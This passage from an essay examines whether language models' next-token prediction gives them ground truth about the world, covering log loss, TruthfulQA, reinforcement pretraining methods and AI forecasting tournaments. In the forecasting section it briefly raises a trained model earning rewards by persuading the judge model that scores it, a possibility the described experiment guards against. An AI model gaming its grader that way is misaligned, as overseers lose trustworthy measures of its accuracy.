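The learning rule matches too. With a continuation factor of 0, the temporal-difference error is C − v(s). If the model gave the token "mat" a probability of 0.2 and "mat" came next, the error for "mat" is 0.8. If it gave another token a probability of 0.1, the error for that token is −0.1. Training on the log loss adjusts the network's score for each token in proportion to these errors.

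A quarter of the nexting predictions, 540 of the 2,160, also had a continuation factor of 0. If those predictions count as part of the robot's knowledge of its world, the form of next-token prediction can't disqualify language models. Sutton's objection must then rest on what the predictions are about and when they are checked.

A language model predicts only the next token, while most of the robot's predictions look further ahead. Modayil and colleagues call models that look only one step ahead "myopic". A language model can partly make up for this, because the probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Perfect next-token probabilities would therefore determine how likely each ending of a story is. But estimating that likelihood usually requires generating many continuations and counting how often each ending occurs, and small errors can build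 up along the way. A general value function with a long horizon gives its estimate in one step.

The policy in next-token prediction also belongs to other people, because the model predicts the mixed behaviour of everyone who wrote the training text. A robot, by contrast, can compare what will happen if it brakes with what will happen if it drives on, and choose. The text does describe many actions along with their results, and a model can learn from these, but hidden causes can mislead it as they misled the clerk with his logbooks.

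The third difference appears when the model is in use. If the software picks each token with exactly the probability that the model gave it, the model's prediction of the next token is bound to be right, because the prediction determines how often each token appears. Whatever the world is like, a chatbot that samples its own next word cannot be wrong about that word in the way that a robot can be wrong when it predicts a bump.

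### Predicting outcomes in words

Researchers have begun to close some of these gaps by training language models to predict the results of their own actions. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a "language successor model". Given the conversation so far and a proposed action, this model writes a short prediction of what will happen if the current policy continues after that action, including whether the task will succeed.

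It learns much as the robot learned about bumps. The agent takes one real step, such as asking a customer a question, and observes the reply. The model then describes what is likely to follow from this new situation. A second prompt combines the real reply with that description, giving more weight to the immediate step. Training then moves the original prediction towards the combined text.

The same language model also uses the predicted futures to criticize the action, suggests a better one, and learns to produce it. In a test of retail customer service with simulated customers, a model with 32 billion weights completed 56% of the tasks after this training, compared with 52% for the better of two standard reinforcement learning methods. It won 32.1% of its Twenty Questions games, compared with 25.6% for the better standard method, though an earlier method that also used verbal evaluations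 won 31.8%. On mathematics, where the agent takes only one action, the method had no advantage.

Hong and colleagues also tested the predictions themselves by having a separate model convert each criticism into a probability of success. On retail tasks, these probabilities accounted for 33% of the variation in results, up from 18% before training. A conventional value function, which outputs only a number, accounted for 41%.

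The method therefore gives a language model long-range predictions about its own policy, and real replies from the environment correct them, at least during training. But the method loses the exactness that Sutton valued. Arithmetic gives the difference between 0.5 and 0.81, while here one language model has to combine the descriptions and another has to judge what they imply. Hong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the method depends on the original model's ability to imagine plausible futures.

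### Choosing the questions and judging the answers

Someone has to decide what a learner should predict. Ring shows how much good choices can achieve with a thought experiment about a robot that has a camera, wheels and a finger that senses touch. The robot first predicts whether it would feel something if it extended the finger, then whether it would feel something if it turned first, then how far it would have to roll before it would feel something. After twelve layers, it has predictions that correspond roughly to walls, rooms, doorways and floor plans. A wall, for example, is a place where the robot can roll along for some time and always have something to touch at its side. But Ring chose every prediction by hand and assumed that the robot could learn each one perfectly. He says that how an agent could choose its own predictions is an open question.

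Working systems have had the same difficulty. Kearney and Pilarski (2019) point out in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* that engineers decided what the controllers of bionic limbs and laser welders should predict, and how the machines should use the predictions. Kearney and Oxton (2019) also question in *Making Meaning* how far such predictions amount to concepts of the environment. Pretraining avoids the problem of choosing what to predict by always predicting the next token, though the people who wrote the text had already decided what was worth mentioning.

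An accurate prediction may also be useless. In *What's a good prediction?* (2020), Kearney, Koop and Pilarski trained two predictors of what an agent would feel by touch in a simple walled area in Minecraft. One used the agent's view of its surroundings. The other had a single input that never changed, so it could only repeat roughly what the agent had just felt. The second had the lower error by a standard measure, because touch seldom changes from one moment to the next, but it gave no warning of a wall.

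The damage became clear when the researchers used each predictor to make further predictions about whether there was a wall to the left or right. The predictions based on the second predictor indicated a wall on the left even while the agent was turning away from it. The failure barely showed in the standard measure. Kearney and colleagues propose examining how heavily the learner relies on each input and how stable that reliance has become. This separated the good predictor from the bad one, though they tried it only in this one simple world.

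A language model cannot get a low loss by repeating the latest token, because that predicts text poorly. But a low average error still does not show that the model's predictions will support good decisions.

The average also depends on which situations one includes. Kearney and Pilarski use an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a traveller correctly identifies a barn in a district full of fake barn fronts. He is right by luck, because he would have called the fronts barns too. He can reliably identify barns by sight in the country as a whole but not in that district, and no fact determines which area is the correct one for measuring his accuracy. The same problem arises for a robot that has learned in one pen or a language model tested on one collection of text.

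### Caesar, mathematics and other people's moods

Ring goes further than Sutton's principle by suggesting that all knowledge is private and consists of predictions about one's own sensations and actions. "My keys are in my pocket" means that if I put my hand in my pocket, I will probably feel keys. "Most people like ice cream" means that if I give somebody ice cream, I will probably see their mood improve.

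In the 1920s and 1930s, the Vienna Circle, and A. J. Ayer in Britain, held a similar view. They thought a statement about the world has meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it, and some of them said its meaning is the method of verifying it. Statements about the past were a problem for this view. Ayer at first accepted that a statement about history is a rule for predicting what historians will find, but he later gave this up. If every record of Caesar crossing the Rubicon disappeared, historians' predictions would change, but Caesar would still have crossed it.

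Beliefs about other minds raise a similar difficulty. If I believe a guest likes ice cream, I may predict that he will smile when I serve it. But he may hate it and smile out of politeness, so the prediction succeeds even though the belief is false. I can also predict what he will do when he thinks nobody is looking, but he might keep up the pretence. W. V. Quine raised a more general problem, that a single statement rarely implies any observation unless it is combined with other statements. For example, the prediction that I will feel my keys when I reach for them also depends on my fingers not being numb.

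Ring replies cautiously that it is "not inconceivable" that layers of prediction could one day represent historical and mathematical facts, and he notes that people need years of learning before they can understand such things. He also says that nobody yet knows the limits of the method. His reply does not answer the objections, because someone who denies that knowledge of Caesar's crossing consists of predictions will not be persuaded by more layers of them.

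Sutton's position is easier to defend when he claims less. His proposal in a 2000 note covers "much if not most" of our knowledge. The verification principle concerns what a machine can maintain without help, not what sentences mean. A machine might understand a sentence about Caesar and still depend on people to correct it. The principle also doesn't require every check to involve the senses. Since Sutton counted Deep Blue's search as verification, he could also count a computer's check of a mathematical proof. Sutton and colleagues face the verificationists' problems again when they propose to extend value functions to "a theory of all world knowledge."

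By the standards of the predictive theory, a model trained only on text has a better claim to know about history than about everyday objects such as chairs. A historian who doubts a claim about Caesar usually checks it against other documents. If the claim amounts to predictions about future experience, most of them concern what those documents contain, and pretraining teaches a model to make predictions of that kind. The historian still has the advantage of choosing which document to open next, whereas a base model learns from whatever passage its developers supply.

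## What the next token is ground truth about

In pretraining, the training program compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, so Sutton's claim that there is no ground truth in large language models is wrong about that phase. But ground truth is always about something in particular. The token after "The capital of Australia is" might be ground truth about Australia, or only about the person who wrote the sentence. Which it is depends on how the training program computes the penalty for each prediction.

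### What the average penalty measures

The log loss on a single token, minus the logarithm of its probability, means little by itself, because the same words continue differently in different documents. Training reduces the average. Write p(w) for the share of documents in which token w comes next, and q(w) for the model's probability. Then

average loss = −Σ p(w) log q(w) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where the sum runs over every token on the model's list. H(p) is the entropy, −Σ p(w) log p(w). It is the average penalty for a predictor that uses the true shares, and it measures how unpredictable the text itself is. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra penalty for using q instead, Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)). It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every token. The best possible model is therefore the one whose probabilities match how often people write each continuation.

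Imagine a hundred documents that contain the words "The capital of Australia is". In 70 of them the next word is "Canberra", and in 30 it is "Sydney". A predictor that gives Canberra 70% and Sydney 30% has an average loss of

0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.61

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A predictor that puts 99% on Canberra and 1% on Sydney has an average loss of

0.7 × 0.010 + 0.3 × 4.605 = 1.39

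The second predictor is right about Australia, but its loss is more than twice as high. Even a predictor that gives each city 50% does better, with a loss of 0.69. The loss depends on what the documents say, including the thirty mistaken ones, and not on where the Australian parliament meets.

In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) welcomes this result. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything people say and write, and who thought frequency of use was its main organising principle. On that definition, a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text has learned exactly what it should. Borchmann was answering linguists who complain that language models lack a deep grammar, or any link between words and things. His answer is less effective against Sutton, who agrees that language models model language but objects that they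 model nothing else.

### The atlas and the forum

A model normally reads more than five words before it predicts. Suppose that 60 of the hundred documents are atlases, which all correctly name Canberra. The other 40 are posts on a careless travel forum, of which 10 name Canberra and 30 name Sydney. The overall split is still 70 to 30, but a model that can distinguish atlases from forum posts can predict the city more accurately.

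| What the model has learned | Loss in atlases | Loss on the forum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall 70/30 split | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| The kind of writer, but not the capital | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| The kind of writer and the capital | 0 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

The model in the middle row recognises an atlas and has learned that atlases are correct, but it hasn't learned which city is the capital, so it gives each city 50%. It has also learned how often forum users write "Sydney". Only the model that has learned about both Australia and the writers gets the loss down to 0.22.

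*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) uses the same idea in a mathematical model of text. In the model, each document has a hidden context that changes the probabilities of the next word, while all documents share the language's short-range patterns. If a story begins in a bar, for example, "three course menu" becomes less likely, even where the last few words would allow it.

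Pretraining therefore favours learning that Canberra is the capital, provided that some writers are reliable and the model can recognise their documents. The fact also helps predict other text, such as parliamentary news, quiz answers and embassy addresses. Because a network has a limited number of weights, it is more efficient to learn the fact once and use it everywhere. On the forum, however, a model that has learned the fact still gets its lowest loss by assigning Sydney a probability of 75%.

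### A test made of popular mistakes

In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family, as one would expect if larger models are better at predicting what people write, including popular mistakes. The best model was GPT-3 with a prompt that presented the answers as those of a professor told to give the literal truth, which made the document look more like the atlas in the Canberra example.

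Those models are long out of date, but scale alone does not seem to have solved the problem. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base model of GPT-4 did only slightly better on the test than GPT-3.5, and that post-training on human preferences then brought a large improvement. This post-training supplies few new facts about watermelon seeds. It more probably changes which sort of writer the model imitates, so that the model uses facts it learned in pretraining. Later scores call for some caution, because in 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules could pick the right option in the multiple-choice version about 80% of the time without seeing the question.

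### Opinions and records

In a page of football results, the token after "Leeds 2, Burnley" depends on how many goals Burnley scored, not on what the writer wanted. The same is true of the readings in a weather station's log or the results in a scientific paper. If a tutorial shows a line of code that multiplies 17 by 23 and then the program's output, the next token is 391 because a computer calculated it. In text like this, what a person will write is nearly the same as what happened, so Sutton's contrast between the two is much weaker. The contrast still holds for a sentence that begins "The best football club in England is", where the next token reflects only the writer's loyalties.

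Records can even contain knowledge that none of their authors had. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, gives an example that it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers on the dangers of AI. Doctors facing a new disease they don't understand record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later ran a fever. They don't need a theory of the disease to record the fever, because they have seen the thermometer. A model that has to predict "fever" before reading it will do better if it has learned how the disease develops, which the doctors never worked out.

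The essay adds that the model could predict which medicine would help. That does not follow as easily, because doctors choose medicines for reasons their notes may leave out, as in the hospital where they gave the drug mostly to severe cases.

Records also match events imperfectly. If one page of results in a hundred misprints a score, the best predictor assigns some probability to misprints. Medical journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a patient in a published report is more likely to have a rare condition than a patient in a waiting room. And text often describes events out of order. A match report usually opens with the final score, so the model is left to predict how the writer will describe the goals. A model that predicts such text well may not be good at forecasting events that nobody has reported yet.

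A harder problem arises when opinions and records disagree. Until the 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but bacteria turned out to cause most of them. If a model learned only from earlier medical writing, its best prediction after "Stomach ulcers are caused by" would be "stress" or "acid". If the case notes also showed more lasting recoveries among patients who happened to take antibiotics for something else, the model would lower its loss by predicting those recoveries too. But the log loss doesn't require the model's continuations of the textbook and the case notes to agree. The penalty for predicting "bacteria" in the textbook would remain high however much the case notes supported it.

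### Does good prediction require understanding?

Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Yudkowsky (2023) made this point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* to argue against the common assumption that a model trained to predict human writing can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. One of his examples is a web page that lists the products of pairs of prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The person writing the page can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model predicting the page gets 8,633 first and has to find the factors, which is much harder, and practically impossible when the primes are very large.

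Yudkowsky makes the same point about time. A person may spend days on a piece of writing, while the network has a fixed number of steps to predict each token. He also distinguishes making an error from predicting one. An actress who knows you well enough to imitate the mistakes you would make is not as prone to mistakes as you are. Likewise, a model that assigns Sydney a 75% probability on the forum need not be mistaken about Australia.

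The argument refutes the assumption that training stops rewarding improvement at the human level, since the log loss can continue to fall after a predictor has surpassed the writers. But it doesn't show what any particular network will learn. Yudkowsky himself says that a GPT model obviously won't factor large numbers. A network with limited size and computing time reduces its loss where that is easiest, so it may get better at spelling and style long before it gets better at medicine. It can also predict a written chain of reasoning by carrying out the same steps as the writer, and so reach the writer's conclusions without any deeper knowledge. One commenter on the post complained that the title is about what the models are, while the argument is only about the task they are trained on.

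A prediction can also be difficult without being about the outside world. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone makes up a string of nonsense words that ends in "mongo". A mind that gave "mongo" a 20% probability beforehand would be astonishingly clever, but it would have used all that cleverness to understand one person.

Yudkowsky took part of his argument from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. In an earlier interview, Patel asked Sutskever whether next-token prediction could ever surpass human performance. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token." He granted that this is statistics, but said a model has to understand what in the world produces the statistics in order to compress them. He said people behave as they do because of their thoughts, feelings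 and ideas, and he thought a model could deduce all of these from text. The model might then go beyond its data by working out what a person far more capable than anyone alive would do.

However, the reality that led to a token is often a fact about the writer. Someone wrote "Sydney" on the forum because they held a false belief, and Sutskever's own examples are thoughts and feelings. To that extent, his argument supports Sutton's description of language models as models of people. But people spend their days observing things, so a good model of them would have to include much of what they observe.

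His argument also depends on the words "well enough" in his question. A model with a moderately low loss may have found rules that work for most text and fail elsewhere. Even perfect prediction would leave some questions open, because two different accounts of the world could fit exactly the same text, as with hospital records that omit severity.

### Episodes one token long

In an October 2025 essay, Patel argued that imitation learning is continuous with reinforcement learning. He called it "short horizon RL", with episodes one token long. The model predicts the next token and receives a reward in proportion to how well it predicted.

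Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, give the mathematics behind this comparison. Let the model draw a token w from its own probabilities, as a reinforcement learner would choose an action, and give it the reward

r = 1/q(w) if w is the token in the text, and 0 otherwise

On average, the standard reinforcement learning update with this reward equals the update from the log loss. For example, if the model gives the right token a probability of 0.2, it draws that token one time in five and receives a reward of 5 each time it does.

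But this reward is strange because its average stays at 1 however well the model predicts. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.2, it draws that token one time in five and receives 5 each time, which averages 1. If it improves and gives the token 0.7, it draws it seven times in ten and receives 1/0.7 each time, which also averages 1. The update still improves the predictions because it treats the reward as a fixed number during each step, and the formula sets a new reward afterward.

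A fixed reward of 1 for every match would be closer to what people usually mean by a reward, but it would favour giving the most common continuation every time, while the log loss favours the true proportions. In the Canberra example, a model that sees only the five words and guesses in the true proportions, Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney 30%, matches the text in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of documents. A model that always guesses Canberra matches it in 70%.

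Calling pretraining a series of one-token episodes also leaves out the consequences of actions, which Sutton cares about most. Even after a wrong guess, the model's next prediction starts from the real text. Sutton told Patel that with tokens, "if you predict them, you don't influence them." Wu and colleagues likewise note that ordinary training takes its tokens from the collected text, not from the model's own output. Patel is right that the two methods share an update rule, but an episode that ends after one token is too short for a prediction to affect what comes next.

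### Human text as a starting point

Patel agreed in the essay that the next token is ground truth only about what a person was likely to say, but he thought it mattered more whether a model of people helps a system learn from other kinds of ground truth. Sutton had told him that there must be a truth for prior knowledge to be about. Patel in effect answered that the truth can come later. After pretraining, developers had used reinforcement learning to get models to solve new olympiad problems and write working applications, and nobody knew how to train a model to do either from scratch. Patel compared Sutton's complaint to telling someone pasteurising milk to stop heating it because people will drink it cold.

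In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) have since measured how much human text such training needs. They pretrained a model with one billion weights on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them from high-quality mathematical text, and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers and providing no worked solutions to copy.

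Reinforcement learning after 4 billion tokens of pretraining raised the model's accuracy on school-level problems from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did as well as the usual sequence of demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning. Training the earliest saved copies of the model was unreliable, and some runs produced no improvement. On harder, competition-style problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining data increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times larger did.

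These results support Patel. What the model learned by predicting text became useful prior knowledge once a reward defined a right answer, and the amount of text was tiny by current standards. But the results come from mathematics, where Sutton had already conceded that a system can have a goal. The prior knowledge also helped most when the text resembled the task.

Wu and colleagues found that the form of the starting point also matters. They changed the reward in their formula during pretraining so that some models became more confident in their predictions and others spread their probabilities more widely. In later reinforcement learning, the more confident models did better at mathematics, though one might expect the others to explore better because they would try more alternatives.

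Sutton told Patel that starting from human knowledge isn't bad in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers get locked into that approach and lose to methods that scale. In the essay, Patel considers AlphaGo, which started from human games and became superhuman, and AlphaZero, which learned without them and became even stronger. Patel expects methods that start from nothing to win eventually in other fields too. He denies only that the first general AI must be built that way, which is compatible with much of what Sutton predicts.

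### Rewarding a model for reasoning its way to the token

Since 2025 several groups have applied reinforcement learning to next-token prediction. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model writes out its reasoning before it predicts how a passage continues. It makes eight attempts at each passage. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation, and 0 otherwise.

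"Reinforcement Pre-Training" describes training a model of 14 billion weights, which could already reason, to predict the next token in 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, using only positions where that token was hard to guess. Before this training, reasoning made the model's predictions far worse. On the hardest tokens in a separate test set, it was right 1.4% of the time when it reasoned first and 20.4% when it predicted directly. After training, it was right 23.8% of the time when it reasoned first. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

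Dong and colleagues also gave the original model ordinary next-token training on the same mathematical text, and its score on a set of reasoning problems fell from 51.2% to 10.7%. The model given the new training scored 56.3%. The drop suggests that ordinary training on a small set of solutions damages a model that has already learned to reason, so it is a weak baseline for judging the new training.

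A second method, from the chip company Nvidia, has a fairer one. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward each piece of reasoning by how much it helps:

reward = log p(next token | text and reasoning) − log p(next token | text alone)

A slowly updated copy of the model supplies the second probability. If the reasoning raises the probability of the real token from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability, the reward is negative. The average reward equals the reduction in average log loss, so this method still favours the true proportions, unlike a reward for exact matches, which favours the most common continuation.

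Hatamizadeh and colleagues used a new method to raise the average score of a base model with 1.7 billion weights on mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%. Ordinary training on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. After identical post-training for all the models, the advantage was smaller, at 42.5% against 39.9%. In another comparison, the new method reached 43.4% with 170 million tokens, while ordinary training with the same amount of computation used 6 billion tokens and reached 38.0%. The method also worked on ordinary web pages. A larger model's average rose sharply, but its score on one mathematics competition fell from 70.6% to 57.2% before post-training restored it.

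This training achieved more with 170 million tokens than ordinary training did with 35 times as many, without any new information about the world. The model does take actions, since it chooses its reasoning and the reward depends on that choice. But the next token is the same whatever reasoning it chooses, and the reward measures only how that reasoning changed the model's own prediction. By Silver and Sutton's test for experience, this training makes better use of the same text but adds no contact with the world.

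What the model learns to reason about still depends on the text. Dong and colleagues print its reasoning about a passage on calculating the length of a vector. The passage breaks off after "we can go over some", and the model lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as possible next words, using what teaching materials usually offer after a formula. This requires reasoning about what the author would write, but not calculating a vector's length. If the missing token were the result of a calculation, the model could earn the reward by doing the mathematics.

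Later methods change other parts of the design. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason to predict a whole segment of text instead of one token. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) rewards exact matches on uncertain tokens and uses the ordinary log loss for the easy ones, so the model trains on all the text. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies the idea to networks that pass their internal state through the same layers several times before predicting, which allows more computation without written reasoning. In all three, the collected text still provides the right answer.

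*From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) criticises this approach. It calls matching the next token a proxy, because most passages could reasonably continue in several ways, whereas a mathematics problem has a definite answer. Its own method rewards the model for solving a task, so the model would gain nothing by writing "Sydney" to match a careless forum user. However, somebody would first have to supply the correct answer or a program that can check it.

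## Whether language models can predict events

Sutton's claim that language models can't predict what will happen is the easiest part of his objection to test. Researchers can ask a model about an event that has not happened yet, then compare its answer with the outcome. Many have done this since 2024, and the models have improved so quickly that results from 2025 are already a poor guide to how well current models predict.

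### What makes a test fair

A test of prediction requires that the model did not learn the outcome in training. If it names the winner of a past election, it may only be repeating its training data. The outcome can also leak through a search tool that returns an article with the wrong date, or through the choice of questions. Suppose a researcher collects all the questions that have been settled by March, and one of them is whether a minister will resign before December. Only a resignation could have settled that question so early, so its presence in the collection reveals the answer. Questions about events that are still in the future avoid all these problems.

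The test also needs a baseline. In many collections most questions resolve "no", so a forecaster who knows nothing about any particular event can do fairly well by giving them all a low probability. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, measured how well this strategy does. Giving every question an 18.8% chance, the rate at which similar questions had resolved "yes" in an earlier tournament, scored 22.3 points. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 38.6, so its forecasts reflected some information about the individual events. Human forecasters are harder to beat than this baseline.

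Finally, the score should reward honest probabilities. The usual choice is the Brier score,

Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. If it rains on 70% of such days, her average is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

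If she exaggerates and says 90%, her average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. A score is called proper if nobody can expect to do better by misreporting what they believe. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens, so an average near 0.25 shows no useful knowledge.

### The tournaments

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or post probabilities. Its dataset questions ask how published series, such as economic statistics or share prices, will change. In 2025 the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and projected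 that language models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

They did so slightly early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In a preliminary ranking that uses only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

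The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, and the institute adjusts statistically for the difference in difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares continually improving models with one set of human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Early rankings can also be misleading. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in the preliminary ranking in March 2026, but three of them had fallen below by April as more questions resolved.

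Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the machines. It compares the two teams by

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

averaged over questions. In the second quarter of 2025 the team of the ten best bots scored −20.03, which means that it typically gave the real outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, puts the latest score at −0.26, or about 99.7% as much. The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

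### Who did the predicting?

These competitors are deployed systems, and most contain much more than a language model. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, filters the results, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

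Search accounts for part of the performance, since a model with fixed weights has no information about last week's events. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) found that small models improved greatly when given relevant news articles, even though none of the articles came from the month before a question resolved. Combining forecasts helps less reliably. In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten.

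Market questions raise another problem, because a system can look up the current price and repeat it. Vaticinus Research, a little-known group, examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench in the preprint *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). It found that the models' forecasts added almost no useful information to the price. In the one round with published human forecasts, superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the models. A system that copies a market price is predicting what people think, which is what Sutton says language models do.

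The dataset questions are better evidence against him, because they usually have no market price for a model to copy. But they suit machines. A good forecast often requires looking up a long data series and working out how often it has risen over similar periods, and a machine can do this faster and for longer than a person.

### Letting events correct the model

Researchers can also train a language model by checking its predictions against events instead of tokens. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-weight model this way on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, economics and business. The events had already happened, but only after the model's pretraining data ended, and the model saw only news published before the forecast date.

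The model reasoned about each question four times and ended each attempt with a probability. Each attempt's reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is the log loss with the sign reversed. Suppose the event happened and the four attempts gave it 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The rewards are −1.61, −0.92, −0.51 and −0.22, and their average is about −0.81. Training makes the reasoning in the two above-average attempts more likely and the reasoning in the other two less likely.

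An earlier experiment, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), used a smaller model and the Brier score as the reward. In both experiments, the test questions came after all the training questions.

| Forecaster | Test questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-weight model, before training | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 |
| The same, median of seven answers | 293 from Metaculus | 0.239 |
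| The same, after training on outcomes | 293 from Metaculus | 0.179 |
| Untrained model seven times larger | 293 from Metaculus | 0.211 |
| 14-billion-weight model, before training | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 |
| The same, after training, seven answers combined | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.190 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.202 |
| Market price | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.151 |

Before training on outcomes, the larger of the two trained models did hardly better than someone who always answers 50%. Afterwards it easily beat a model seven times its size. Yet the 5,120 yes-or-no answers it trained on contain at most 5,120 bits of information, about as much as a hundred words of English, so it can't have learned much about politics or business from them. It more probably learned how far to trust what it already knew and what it read in the articles. The average gap between its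 stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 0.22 to 0.10. These results fit well with Patel's suggestion that human text supplies a prior, which other kinds of truth can then correct.

The smaller model never became as accurate as the market, but its forecasts contained information that the market price did not. In a simulation that traded one share on every question, at the market price plus a cent for costs, the model made a profit of $52, compared with $39 for o1.

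The way rewards are scaled during training also affects forecasts. A standard method divides each reward by the spread of rewards among attempts at the same question, which makes a very bad forecast count for little more than a slightly bad one. In the 2025 experiment, a model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least twenty times at a press conference, its response described the chance as "almost zero" and gave a forecast of 0.000. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, though the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

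The choice of proper scoring rule affects how a model forecasts, even though all such rules favour honest probabilities. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained copies of one model with five different proper scoring rules. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, but the copy trained on the log score was better calibrated.

The models in the table were given their news articles. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that ran its own searches, so training on the outcomes also rewarded choosing good evidence. The model's search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, and its calibration improved by 30 to 40%. It scored better than four leading models given the same tools, but its score of 0.254 is no better than always predicting 50% would get under the usual Brier formula.

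These models' forecasts are still scored against news reports rather than the events themselves. In the 2026 experiment, a separate language model read later articles to decide what had happened. That model never saw the forecasts, so the model being trained could not earn rewards by persuading it. But if the articles misreported an event, training would have rewarded the wrong answer.

### Predicting the results of experiments

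The forecasting systems also search the news and have had further training, so they show little about what pretraining alone can do. BrainBench, a neuroscience test published in 2024 by Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues, is more informative. It pairs each of 200 abstracts from recent papers with a version in which experts changed the result but kept the background and methods. The task is to pick the real abstract.

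The researchers computed the probability each model assigned to the two versions, token by token, and took the more probable version as the model's choice of the actual laboratory result. This used only next-token prediction, without asking the models a question. Fifteen models averaged 81%, while 171 neuroscientists averaged 63%. Guessing would give 50%. Base models did better than versions of the same models trained for chat.

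The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. But in a later study by some of the same researchers, small models trained on neuroscience papers with the text reversed did about as well on the test as models trained on normal text. What these models learned about which results go with which methods probably did not resemble a scientist's reasoning. The test also measures how well models predict published results, and journals are more likely to publish some results than others.

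In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Robb Willer and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments with more than 105,000 American participants. They had the model answer as people of various backgrounds would under each condition. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and of 0.90 in studies that were unpublished when the model's training data ended. Ordinary Americans who forecast the same results did no better. But survey experiments measure what people say, so Sutton could accept this finding without changing his mind.

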